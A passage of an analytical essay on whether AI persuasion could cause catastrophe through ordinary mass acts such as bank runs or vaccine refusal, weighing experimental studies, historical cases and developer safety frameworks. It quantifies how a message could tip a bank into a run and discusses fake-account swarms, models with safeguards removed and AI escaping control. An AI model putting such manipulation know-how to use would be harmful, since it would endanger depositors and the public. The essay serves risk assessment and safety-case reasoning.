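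These refusals also differ in how far they can be undone. Strikers can go back to work the next day, and a parent who changes her mind can have her child vaccinated if the child has not yet caught the disease. A farmer who misses the sowing season has to wait for the next one.

The delay also makes the cause harder to see. When a bank fails the day after a rumour, investigators at least know which day to look at. A man who died of COVID-19 in December 2021 may have read a headline in February, talked to his brother in May and never made a definite decision. Jia and colleagues could count deaths like his only by comparing large groups of people, and nobody can say which deaths a particular message caused. Allen and colleagues published their estimate for early 2021 more than three years later. A developer who watched for sudden disasters after releasing an AI system could easily miss such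 harm.

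## How far AI systems can move many people to act

Humans started the rumours, broadcasts and prophecies behind past bank runs, massacres and refusals. An AI system can write a message or hold a conversation much more cheaply than a person can, and recent experiments suggest it can also be more convincing. But how many people it moves to act depends just as much on how many it reaches and whether they act in time.

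### Reach, effect and timing

A message's reach is the number of relevant people who receive and notice it. The number of acts the message adds is roughly its reach, times the increase it causes in the share of those people who act, times the share of the added acts that happen soon enough to matter.

Suppose an AI system spreads an alarming message about a bank with 200,000 customers, and 30% of them notice it. Its reach is 60,000. If one in 100 of those people withdraws her savings because of the message, and they all do so on the same day, the bank faces

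200,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 × 1 = 600

extra withdrawals. In Diamond's simple model, a bank of this size reaches its tipping point only after 62,500 withdrawals beyond normal demand, so the message has achieved about 1% of what a run would need.

| Customers who notice | Share of those who withdraw | Extra withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 600 |
| 100% | 1% | 2,000 |
| 30% | 20% | 12,000 |
| 30% | 100% | 60,000 |
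| 100% | 31.25% | 62,500 |

A more convincing message could not close this gap by itself. Even if everyone who noticed the message withdrew their money, the bank would still be 2,500 withdrawals short of its tipping point. If a third of them did, roughly the share who said in the 2025 UK survey that they were extremely likely to move their money, there would be about 20,000 withdrawals.

Feedback could move many more people to act. If a few hundred depositors withdraw their money, the most nervous of the others may follow, as customers did at the Bank of Saga when they saw the queues.

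A few large depositors could also make up the difference, because the tipping point depends on how much money leaves the bank. If the average customer in the example has $10,000, the bank reaches that point when customers withdraw an extra $625 million. The 600 people who withdrew could do this only if they had more than $1 million each. Few people have that much, so a run of this kind would be a weaker counterexample to the means claim.

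Timing matters more in some cases than in others. If the 600 customers withdrew their money over a month, the bank would face about 20 extra withdrawals a day and might not notice. In an election, the date is already set for everyone, and parents who refuse a vaccine don't need to act at the same time.

Researchers often have to guess how many people saw a message, and the guess can greatly change their estimate of how persuasive it was. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how politicians' use of blame affects donations. Among exposed people who would not otherwise have donated, it persuaded 0.94% if everyone in the average county was exposed, or about 9.45% if only a tenth were. The number of extra donations is the same in both cases, so that number alone can't distinguish a weak message that many people saw from a strong one that few saw.

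### Experiments on opinions

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what people think, because that is easier than measuring what they do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical conversation moved them about 9 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message written by the same model.

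A model's size mattered less to its persuasiveness than its later training. Using ten times as much computing power to build a model added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions moved people by nearly 16 points, and about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

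Elections are a harder test, because many voters already have a firm preference. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before national elections. Each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris's supporters less. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

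These effects are larger than those of typical video adverts, but they are changes in preference, which do not always change votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on a scale where 100 is full support for Harris will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

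A persuader who could already hire skilled people would gain from AI only if it were better or cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know which they were talking to. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved opinions on British political issues by about 14 points, ordinary members of the public by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

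The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied within a second and wrote nearly 300 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests AI has less of an advantage in a headline or a short post, which may be all that most people see of a rumour.

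AI is also much cheaper than human canvassers. The canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour. At that rate, a 14-minute conversation with each of the 60,000 customers who noticed the message about the bank would cost nearly £2 million. An AI system could talk to all of them at once, if they were willing.

In February 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published Liu, Yu and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The paper's new persuasion tests measured how far language models could shift the opinions of other language models, rather than those of people. It reports that recent reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones, and that a training method reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62%. The training is useful for anyone who relies on AI agents that read each other's messages, but it would not make people, such as a depositor who reads a rumour,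 any harder to persuade.

### From opinions to actions

Changed opinions cause harm only when people act on them, and AI's effect on opinions doesn't reliably predict its effect on actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. Some had a neutral chat, and the rest talked to a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or child poverty, without revealing that aim. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

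Persuasive conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

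This suggests that AI is better at getting people who already sympathize with a cause to act than at persuading others to sympathize with it. If the same is true outside these experiments, the danger of mass harm is greatest where many people are already frightened or angry. A test that measured only changes of opinion could miss that danger.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with canvassers using real money, giving 2,888 people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and a conversation with a canvasser by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers, and the rest of AI's advantage came from donors giving more.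 For harms that depend on how many people take part, this six-point difference is more relevant than the 14 pence difference in average donation.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read cards that argued for one side of a question about public policy, investment or health. Others discussed it with a model whose hidden goal was to win them over. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In the other, it had only the goal, along with an instruction not to deceive anyone. The study's raw counts give these shares of people who acted:

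| Act | Read cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to sign a petition on the model's side | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Gave up bonus money for a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Risked bonus money on an investment plan | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Gave up bonus money to try a food supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Only the differences for the petition and the investment are too large to be explained by chance. They are smaller than those in the British petition experiments partly because the cards were also meant to persuade. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were made up, though participants did not know that until the end.

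When instructed to manipulate people, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations, compared with 8.8% without that instruction. Yet it got people to act at almost the same rate either way. A developer who monitored only for manipulative wording could therefore overlook a model that was just as persuasive without it.

All these acts required little of participants, who gave an email address or risked a small bonus. None of them put their savings, health or freedom at risk. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for more demanding choices such as vaccination. The petition experiments are a better guide to a bank run than to a riot, because an insured depositor who moves her savings loses little and can move them back, while joining a riot can lead to injury or prison.

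### How long the effects last

The effect of a conversation fades over weeks and months. In the 2025 experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the comparison with human experts in September 2026, five to ten months after most of them had discussed a political issue. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after talking to AI about Save the Children, people gave no more of a new bonus than those who had had a neutral chat.

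A persuader would therefore struggle to change an autumn election with one conversation in the spring. Fading offers much less protection against a bank run, which can be over in two days. Repeated conversations might also make the effect last longer, but these studies did not test that.

### What happens when people hear the other side

In most of these experiments, people heard one side of an argument and gave their opinion straight away. Outside an experiment, a bank can deny a rumour, and a rival campaign can run its own chatbot. The American chatbots for Harris and Trump each moved some of the other side's supporters, so two equally active campaigns might largely cancel each other out. That would fit the near-zero effect Kalla and Broockman found for late campaign contact.

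When a conversation with an AI model leads someone to believe a conspiracy theory, a second conversation can undo the effect. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with Americans who were unsure about them. The model was about as good at strengthening a false belief as at weakening one, and OpenAI's built-in safeguards did little to stop it from strengthening them. But when people who had come to believe a theory then talked to a model that argued against it, their new belief disappeared.

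That is encouraging, but participants received the correction as part of the experiment and didn't have to look for it. A frightened depositor may move her money before she sees the bank's denial, and may not believe it when she does. She might ask a chatbot whether the rumour is true, which would help if the chatbot had reliable, current information about the bank.

Telling people that a message came from AI seems to offer little protection. The comparison with experts cites earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

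### Chatbots, campaigners and fake accounts

The largest chatbots already reach as many people as a persuader would need. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and probably more than a billion now use some chatbot weekly. If 10 million people in one country asked the same chatbot about their savings, and it moved one in 200 of them to act, 50,000 people would act.

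In normal use, though, a chatbot has no goal of causing a bank run, and its users ask about different things at different times. Its developer can read a sample of its conversations, change its instructions or switch it off. The danger would come from a model that pursued a goal its developer did not intend, or from a developer or intruder who gave it a harmful one. A small bias spread over millions of private conversations could be hard to notice, especially if each answer looked reasonable.

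A campaigner, by contrast, has a goal but no audience. He doesn't need the most advanced model. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the original developer can't see how people use it. A safety test of a company's own chatbot is therefore weak evidence of what a campaigner could do with a different model.

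Getting people to talk to the model is harder. Researchers paid the participants in the experiments, and few people would otherwise choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with an unfamiliar chatbot about immigration. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one American voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of finding people to talk to it, compared with $100 by the usual campaign methods. They also thought campaigns could expand the usual methods much more easily.

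Reach can matter more than persuasiveness, as Allen and colleagues found for vaccine content on Facebook. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms check who their users are and may do so more strictly as AI improves. A campaigner might have to hijack accounts to get past those checks, but could also buy adverts or open new accounts without hacking.

AI can make fake accounts more convincing, because each one can reply to people in its own style instead of repeating the same post. In a secret experiment in 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. Their draft paper claimed that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers decided not to publish it after an outcry about the lack of consent, so the claim never went through peer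 review.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) warns that a swarm, a large group of AI-controlled accounts, could make a fringe view look popular. The accounts keep their own identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond. The warning is based on expert judgment rather than an experiment, and the article does not measure how many people a swarm could move to act.

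If a swarm did work this way, it could push a population past its tipping point by exaggerating how many people were already acting. A depositor who found none of its arguments convincing might still withdraw her savings after seeing hundreds of fake customers say they had withdrawn theirs.

### Acting at the same time

*Artificial Influence* (2023) suggested that an AI system able to persuade millions of people directly might change mass opinion quickly, because it would not have to wait for people to persuade each other. None of the experiments described here tested that. Participants talked to the AI separately, at different times, and could not see what others decided. The experiments can help estimate how many people a persuader might move at the start, but not how many others would follow.

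One experiment measured many people acting on the same day, although it did not involve AI. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message that encouraged them to vote and included pictures of friends who said they had voted. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond and colleagues (2012) checked a sample of users against public voting records. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly, or one for every 1,000 people who saw it, and another 280,000 among the friends of people who saw it.

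So for each person the message directly moved to vote, almost five more voted through the influence of friends. A similar message without the pictures had no detectable effect on voting, which suggests that seeing friends take part made the difference. At the same rates, 60 of the 60,000 bank customers who noticed the alarming message would withdraw their money, and so would 280 of their friends. That is far too few for a run, but withdrawals might spread more than votes did because, unlike voters, people who empty their accounts give their friends a financial reason to hurry.

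The newest models in the persuasion experiments date from early 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. Testing these by spreading a false alarm about a real bank would be unethical. But economists already stage small bank runs in the laboratory, where volunteers decide whether to leave modest sums in an imaginary bank, and they could add an AI persuader to some groups. Comparing those groups with the others would show whether a few persuaded people can lead the rest to withdraw their money, but not how the volunteers would act if their life savings were at risk.

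## Do these cases defeat the claim?

Nobody has shown that an AI system caused a catastrophe by persuading people. But the means claim covers human persuaders too, so older cases can refute it. The table scores the main ones against the four tests. "Lower" means the harm exceeded some of the published thresholds for a catastrophe but not the highest.

| Case | Ordinary acts sufficed | Catastrophic | Persuasion made the difference | No other tested capability | Main reason |
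|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Households destroyed their own food supply because they believed a prophecy. |
| COVID-19 vaccine refusal, United States | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | Declining was easy, but researchers can confidently trace only a small share of refusals to persuasion. |
| Polio vaccine boycott, Nigeria | In part | Arguably | Probably | Yes | Many parents refused, but state leaders had also banned the campaigns. |
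| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | No | Yes | In part | Yes | Radio increased participation, but soldiers, militias and officials organised the killing. |
| Nellie massacre, 1983 | Mostly | Lower | Unclear | Yes | Villagers did the killing, but disputes over land and an election had already divided them. |
| Baghdad bridge crush, 2005 | Yes | Lower | Unclear | Yes | A crowd that dense might have become deadly without a rumour. |
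| Lynchings in India, 2017–18 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Each mob attacked a few people and then stopped. |
| British riots, 2024 | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | The police and courts ended the riots before anyone died. |
| Nazi rise to power, 1932–33 | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Votes helped Hitler, but a president appointed him and the state's forces did the killing. |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Mostly not | Lower | Unclear | Yes | The bank was already weak, and its depositors controlled unusually large sums. |
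| Bank of Saga, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | A baseless email started the run, but the bank survived it. |
| False Associated Press tweet, 2013 | No | No | Yes | No | Hackers sent the message, and prices recovered within minutes. |
| Ulster strike, 1974 | No | No | Unclear | Yes | The strike depended on power workers and armed men. |
| British fuel rush, 2021 | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | BP's warning was true, and the shortage was brief. |

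The Xhosa case passes all four tests. The means claim covers every catastrophe brought about through persuaded people, so one exception refutes it.

A defender could object that Sarhili's position as senior chief was a special means, although his power to enforce his order was limited. Even if that objection succeeded, the defender would still have to account for vaccine refusal in the United States, which did not depend on a chief's order. The estimate of 11,000 deaths linked to misleading Facebook content is rough, but it exceeds the thresholds that require thousands of deaths.

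Refuting the means claim removes one step of the developer's argument, but it does not show that such a catastrophe is likely today. A developer who still wants to skip testing persuasion has to defend the coverage claim directly. The Xhosa case is not evidence for or against that claim, which depends on how AI systems score on other tests.

### Influence as a special means

One way to rescue the means claim is to count influence as a special means. Most people can't address a million listeners, and hardly anyone could convince a nation to kill its cattle. On this reading, RTLM's transmitters and Nongqawuse's credibility both count as special means.

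But counting influence as one of the special means makes the rest of the argument fail. Its fourth step is that developers already test whether a system can supply those means. That step would then be true only if developers test influence, and the argument was meant to show that they don't need to.

Some persuaders also had very little influence at the start. The woman who set off the run on the Bank of Saga sent an email, and other people forwarded it. Most such emails don't spread, so she may have needed luck more than skill. An AI system that talks to millions of people has far more chances for one of its messages to spread.

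### Winning an audience

A better defence is that an AI system would need other dangerous abilities to reach enough people. It might have to open thousands of accounts, pay for them, avoid detection and keep to a plan for weeks. Tests of hacking and autonomy should reveal those abilities before anyone has to measure persuasion.

This defence has some force against a system that starts without an audience, but less than it seems to. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, only as a "research category", which means the company studies such capabilities but does not apply its full set of thresholds to them. A human campaigner could also plan the campaign and open the accounts, and use the AI system only to talk to people.

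The defence fails against a chatbot that many people already use. Suppose a bank fails on a Friday, and on Saturday 40,000 of another bank's 200,000 customers ask the same chatbot whether their money is safe. If its answers lead one in ten of them to withdraw their savings, the bank faces 4,000 extra withdrawals. The chatbot needs no plan or hacking to cause this, because the customers start the conversations and the first bank's failure determines the timing. It doesn't need a harmful goal either. A training flaw that made it too alarmist about banks would have the same effect, because every copy of the model would share the flaw.

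In Diamond's simple model, a bank of this size reaches its tipping point at 62,500 extra withdrawals, so 4,000 would be far too few to reach it unless many customers were already leaving. The example shows only that a system could do this kind of harm without the abilities that other tests measure.

Some of the best support for the coverage claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider persuasion very dangerous. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people would avoid an AI with a reputation for convincing anyone of anything. To succeed anyway, an AI would have to predict how people would react to many possible messages and find the few that worked. That takes general reasoning, which the AI could also use to escape its operators' control. Yudkowsky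 and Soares compare hoping to keep such an AI harmless to training an AI to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

If they are right, an AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything would very probably fail other tests too. But starting a bank run doesn't require winning over people who are on their guard. At lower levels, an AI's persuasiveness can improve without its other abilities improving. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one, and there is no reason to think the training also taught it to hack. That model was far from able to cause a catastrophe in normal conditions. The coverage claim is therefore plausible for extreme persuasiveness but doubtful for modest persuasiveness, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe in a population close to its tipping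 point.

Even a true coverage claim may not help a developer much, because the developer's argument exempts a system from a persuasion test only if it passes the existing tests, and the most capable systems no longer pass them all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It therefore "failed" a cyber test in the sense used here, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. A safeguard against attacks on a bank's computers will not stop a model from alarming the bank's customers.

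### Institutions and existing weaknesses

In many of the cases in the table, somebody stopped the harm. Central banks lent money, police arrested rioters and officials denied rumours. A developer could reasonably argue that modern institutions would stop most attempts to cause a catastrophe through ordinary acts.

This is a good reason to expect a low risk in a well-governed country. But it is a claim about society, so it can't support an inability argument by itself. Suppose a system could start a run on any bank in the world, and central banks had always ended the runs in time. The system could still cause a catastrophe in a country whose central bank had run out of foreign currency.

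Institutions can also be weakest when people need them most. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how separate harms from AI could make each other worse. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, and wealthy people able to protect themselves might see little reason to act. Responding to one emergency also uses up staff and money needed for others, as the COVID-19 response did in British hospitals.

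Bales claims only that this path to existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential, is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might strengthen institutions. But the basic mechanism can also cause harm on a smaller scale. In Bulgaria in 2014, anonymous messages about First Investment Bank set off a huge run a week after the central bank had taken over another bank.

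A related defence is that existing weakness caused the harm and the message only preceded it. Silicon Valley Bank had lost money on its bonds, people in Kano distrusted the federal government, and lungsickness had already killed many Xhosa cattle. This defence is correct for a bank below Goldstein and Pauzner's critical level, which would have failed anyway.

However, it is a poor guide to overall risk. If 40 weak banks each have a 5% chance of failing this year, two will fail on average. If an AI system spreads alarm and raises each bank's chance to 10%, four will fail on average. Suppose investigators find bad loans at all four and correctly conclude that each was weak. On average, two of the four would still have survived without the AI. If every investigation stops at the bad loans, nobody will notice that the AI doubled the number of failures.

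### Whether AI adds anything new

The last defence of the means claim is that people have always been able to start rumours, so AI adds nothing new. This defence fails because the claim is false whoever does the persuading. The point is still relevant to the safety case, because a developer is responsible only for the risk that its system adds.

Karnofsky included persuasion in his 2024 list of dangerous capabilities, but he has since made a strong case that the risk is overrated. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 when he was working at Anthropic, he suggested judging a risk by what happens when a field gains a huge number of capable minds. A million more scientists would produce many more discoveries, but a million more experts in persuasion would probably change little, because political campaigns already spend heavily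 and find hardly any messages with large effects. He thinks the impressive results in AI experiments come mostly from questions that people have not thought about and don't act on, and that changing behaviour is much harder.

He doubts that an AI, or someone using one, could talk strangers into almost anything. But he is very worried about AI companions, which could form long relationships with people and recruit them as allies.

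The evidence on voting supports him, since late campaign contact has almost no average effect in general elections. The evidence on other acts is less reassuring. In the British petition experiments, published after the interview, talking to a chatbot made people considerably more likely to sign. Signing a petition is easy, but moving money between accounts is also easy, so chatbots may be able to persuade people to do that too.

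Karnofsky also mentioned that the political messages that work tend to stress issues on which voters already agree with the candidate. A persuader who wanted a bank run could similarly talk to depositors who were already nervous. The failure of extra persuaders in politics may not carry over to bank runs, because campaigns have competed for votes for generations. Nobody has spent comparable sums on trying to start bank runs, so there is much less evidence about what a large effort would achieve.

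AI could also add to the risk just by making persuasion cheaper. So far the saving seems moderate. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that AI cuts the cost of persuading American voters by no more than about half. More people could afford a campaign at half the cost, but this would not be a new kind of danger.

### How companies and laws treat manipulation

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of the main dangers to test for. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, reserved the highest level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, when it introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely:

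- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can track the capability closely.
- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's high threshold for severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

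OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

The company did not say which criterion persuasion failed. It mentioned its definition of severe harm, so severity may have been the reason. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz can find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the fifth criterion. He agrees that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can deal with after they begin, but he argues that persuasion may not be one of them, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo what they are doing.

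The Xhosa believers behaved in this way when they answered each failed prophecy by killing more cattle. But in the 2025 British experiments, more than half of the effect of talking to GPT-4o had disappeared after a month. Persuasion seems hardest to reverse when the people around a believer share the belief, and experiments on separate individuals do not test that.

A bank run would meet the fifth criterion, since it can be over in two days. Vaccine refusal has killed far more people but probably would not meet it, because health authorities have months to respond. Just restoring the old highest level would not cover bank runs, because depositors who join a run are usually acting in their own interest. A model could therefore start a run without being able to persuade anybody to act against their own interest.

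OpenAI's 2026 governance framework again covers harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework has three capability levels each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and does not yet estimate how severe or probable the harm would be. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than tests before release.

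These policies are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In October, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. The company acknowledged that its current models do not fully follow the new version.

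Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would likely result. Unlike a test of opinions alone, this covers what people do. But it concerns people who interact with the model, and in a bank run most withdrawals may come from people who never interacted with it.

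The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for persuasion. The company recognised the risk but thought researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough for a formal commitment.

The law differs between Europe and California. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. This risk includes the manipulation of large populations as well as of powerful individuals.

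California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but it counts only three ways a model can contribute to a catastrophe. In the first, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that helped a user start a bank run would probably fall outside all three, however much money people lost.

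### A repaired inability argument

A developer can drop the means claim and still argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe through ordinary acts. The argument needs premises about how many people the system could move and what would happen next. For each kind of act, such as withdrawing savings, it could run as follows:

1. Effect size: among people who notice the system's message, it raises the share who act by at most *e*.
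2. Reach: at most *R* relevant people notice the message.
3. Synchrony: at most a share *s* of the added acts happen close enough together to matter.
4. So the system directly adds at most *R* × *e* × *s* acts in time to matter.
5. Unless society is already fragile, this is too few to push participation past the tipping point, even counting the people who would have acted anyway.
6. Institutional brakes: when society is fragile, institutions will usually stop the harm before it becomes catastrophic.
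7. So the probability of a catastrophe stays below the acceptable limit.

In the bank example, if 60,000 of the 200,000 customers notice the message, it persuades 20% of them, and half of those act in time, the system adds 6,000 withdrawals, less than a tenth of the 62,500 needed. But if 60,000 worried customers were already withdrawing money because another bank had failed, the same 6,000 would take the total past the tipping point. The fifth premise covers the first situation, while in the second the claim depends on the sixth.

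Suppose there is a 1% chance that the system's message coincides with such a fragile moment during the period the safety case covers. If the brakes then fail one time in ten, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. If the brakes fail half the time, because the authorities are busy with the kind of overlapping crises Bales describes, the chance is 0.5%. The 1% and the brake failure rates are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate them well.

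A developer can test some of these premises before release, but others depend mostly on society.

| Premise | What a developer can test before release | What depends on society |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Whether the model gets volunteers to take real but harmless actions, including after extra training in persuasion | How frightened or angry people already are |
| Reach | How many people one user could contact through the developer's product | Whether people pass the message on, and whether platforms remove fake accounts |
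| Synchrony | Whether many copies of the model give the same advice when users ask the same question | News and deadlines that lead people to act together |
| Institutional brakes | Very little | Deposit insurance, policing, courts and officials whom people trust |

The developer would have to repeat the argument for every ordinary act that could do great harm, so a red team could still miss one. The developer would also have to renew the argument as conditions change, because the same model could be safe to release in a calm year and become dangerous in a banking crisis.

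OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for reach and synchrony, which developers can observe properly only once people are using a system. A developer that saw thousands of alarming answers about the same bank within an hour could correct the model before most of the bank's customers had asked about it. Monitoring is a weaker reason to skip tests of effect size, because researchers have already run such tests safely with petitions and small donations. Monitoring doesn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download, so the developer has to measure how persuasive such a model could become before publishing it.
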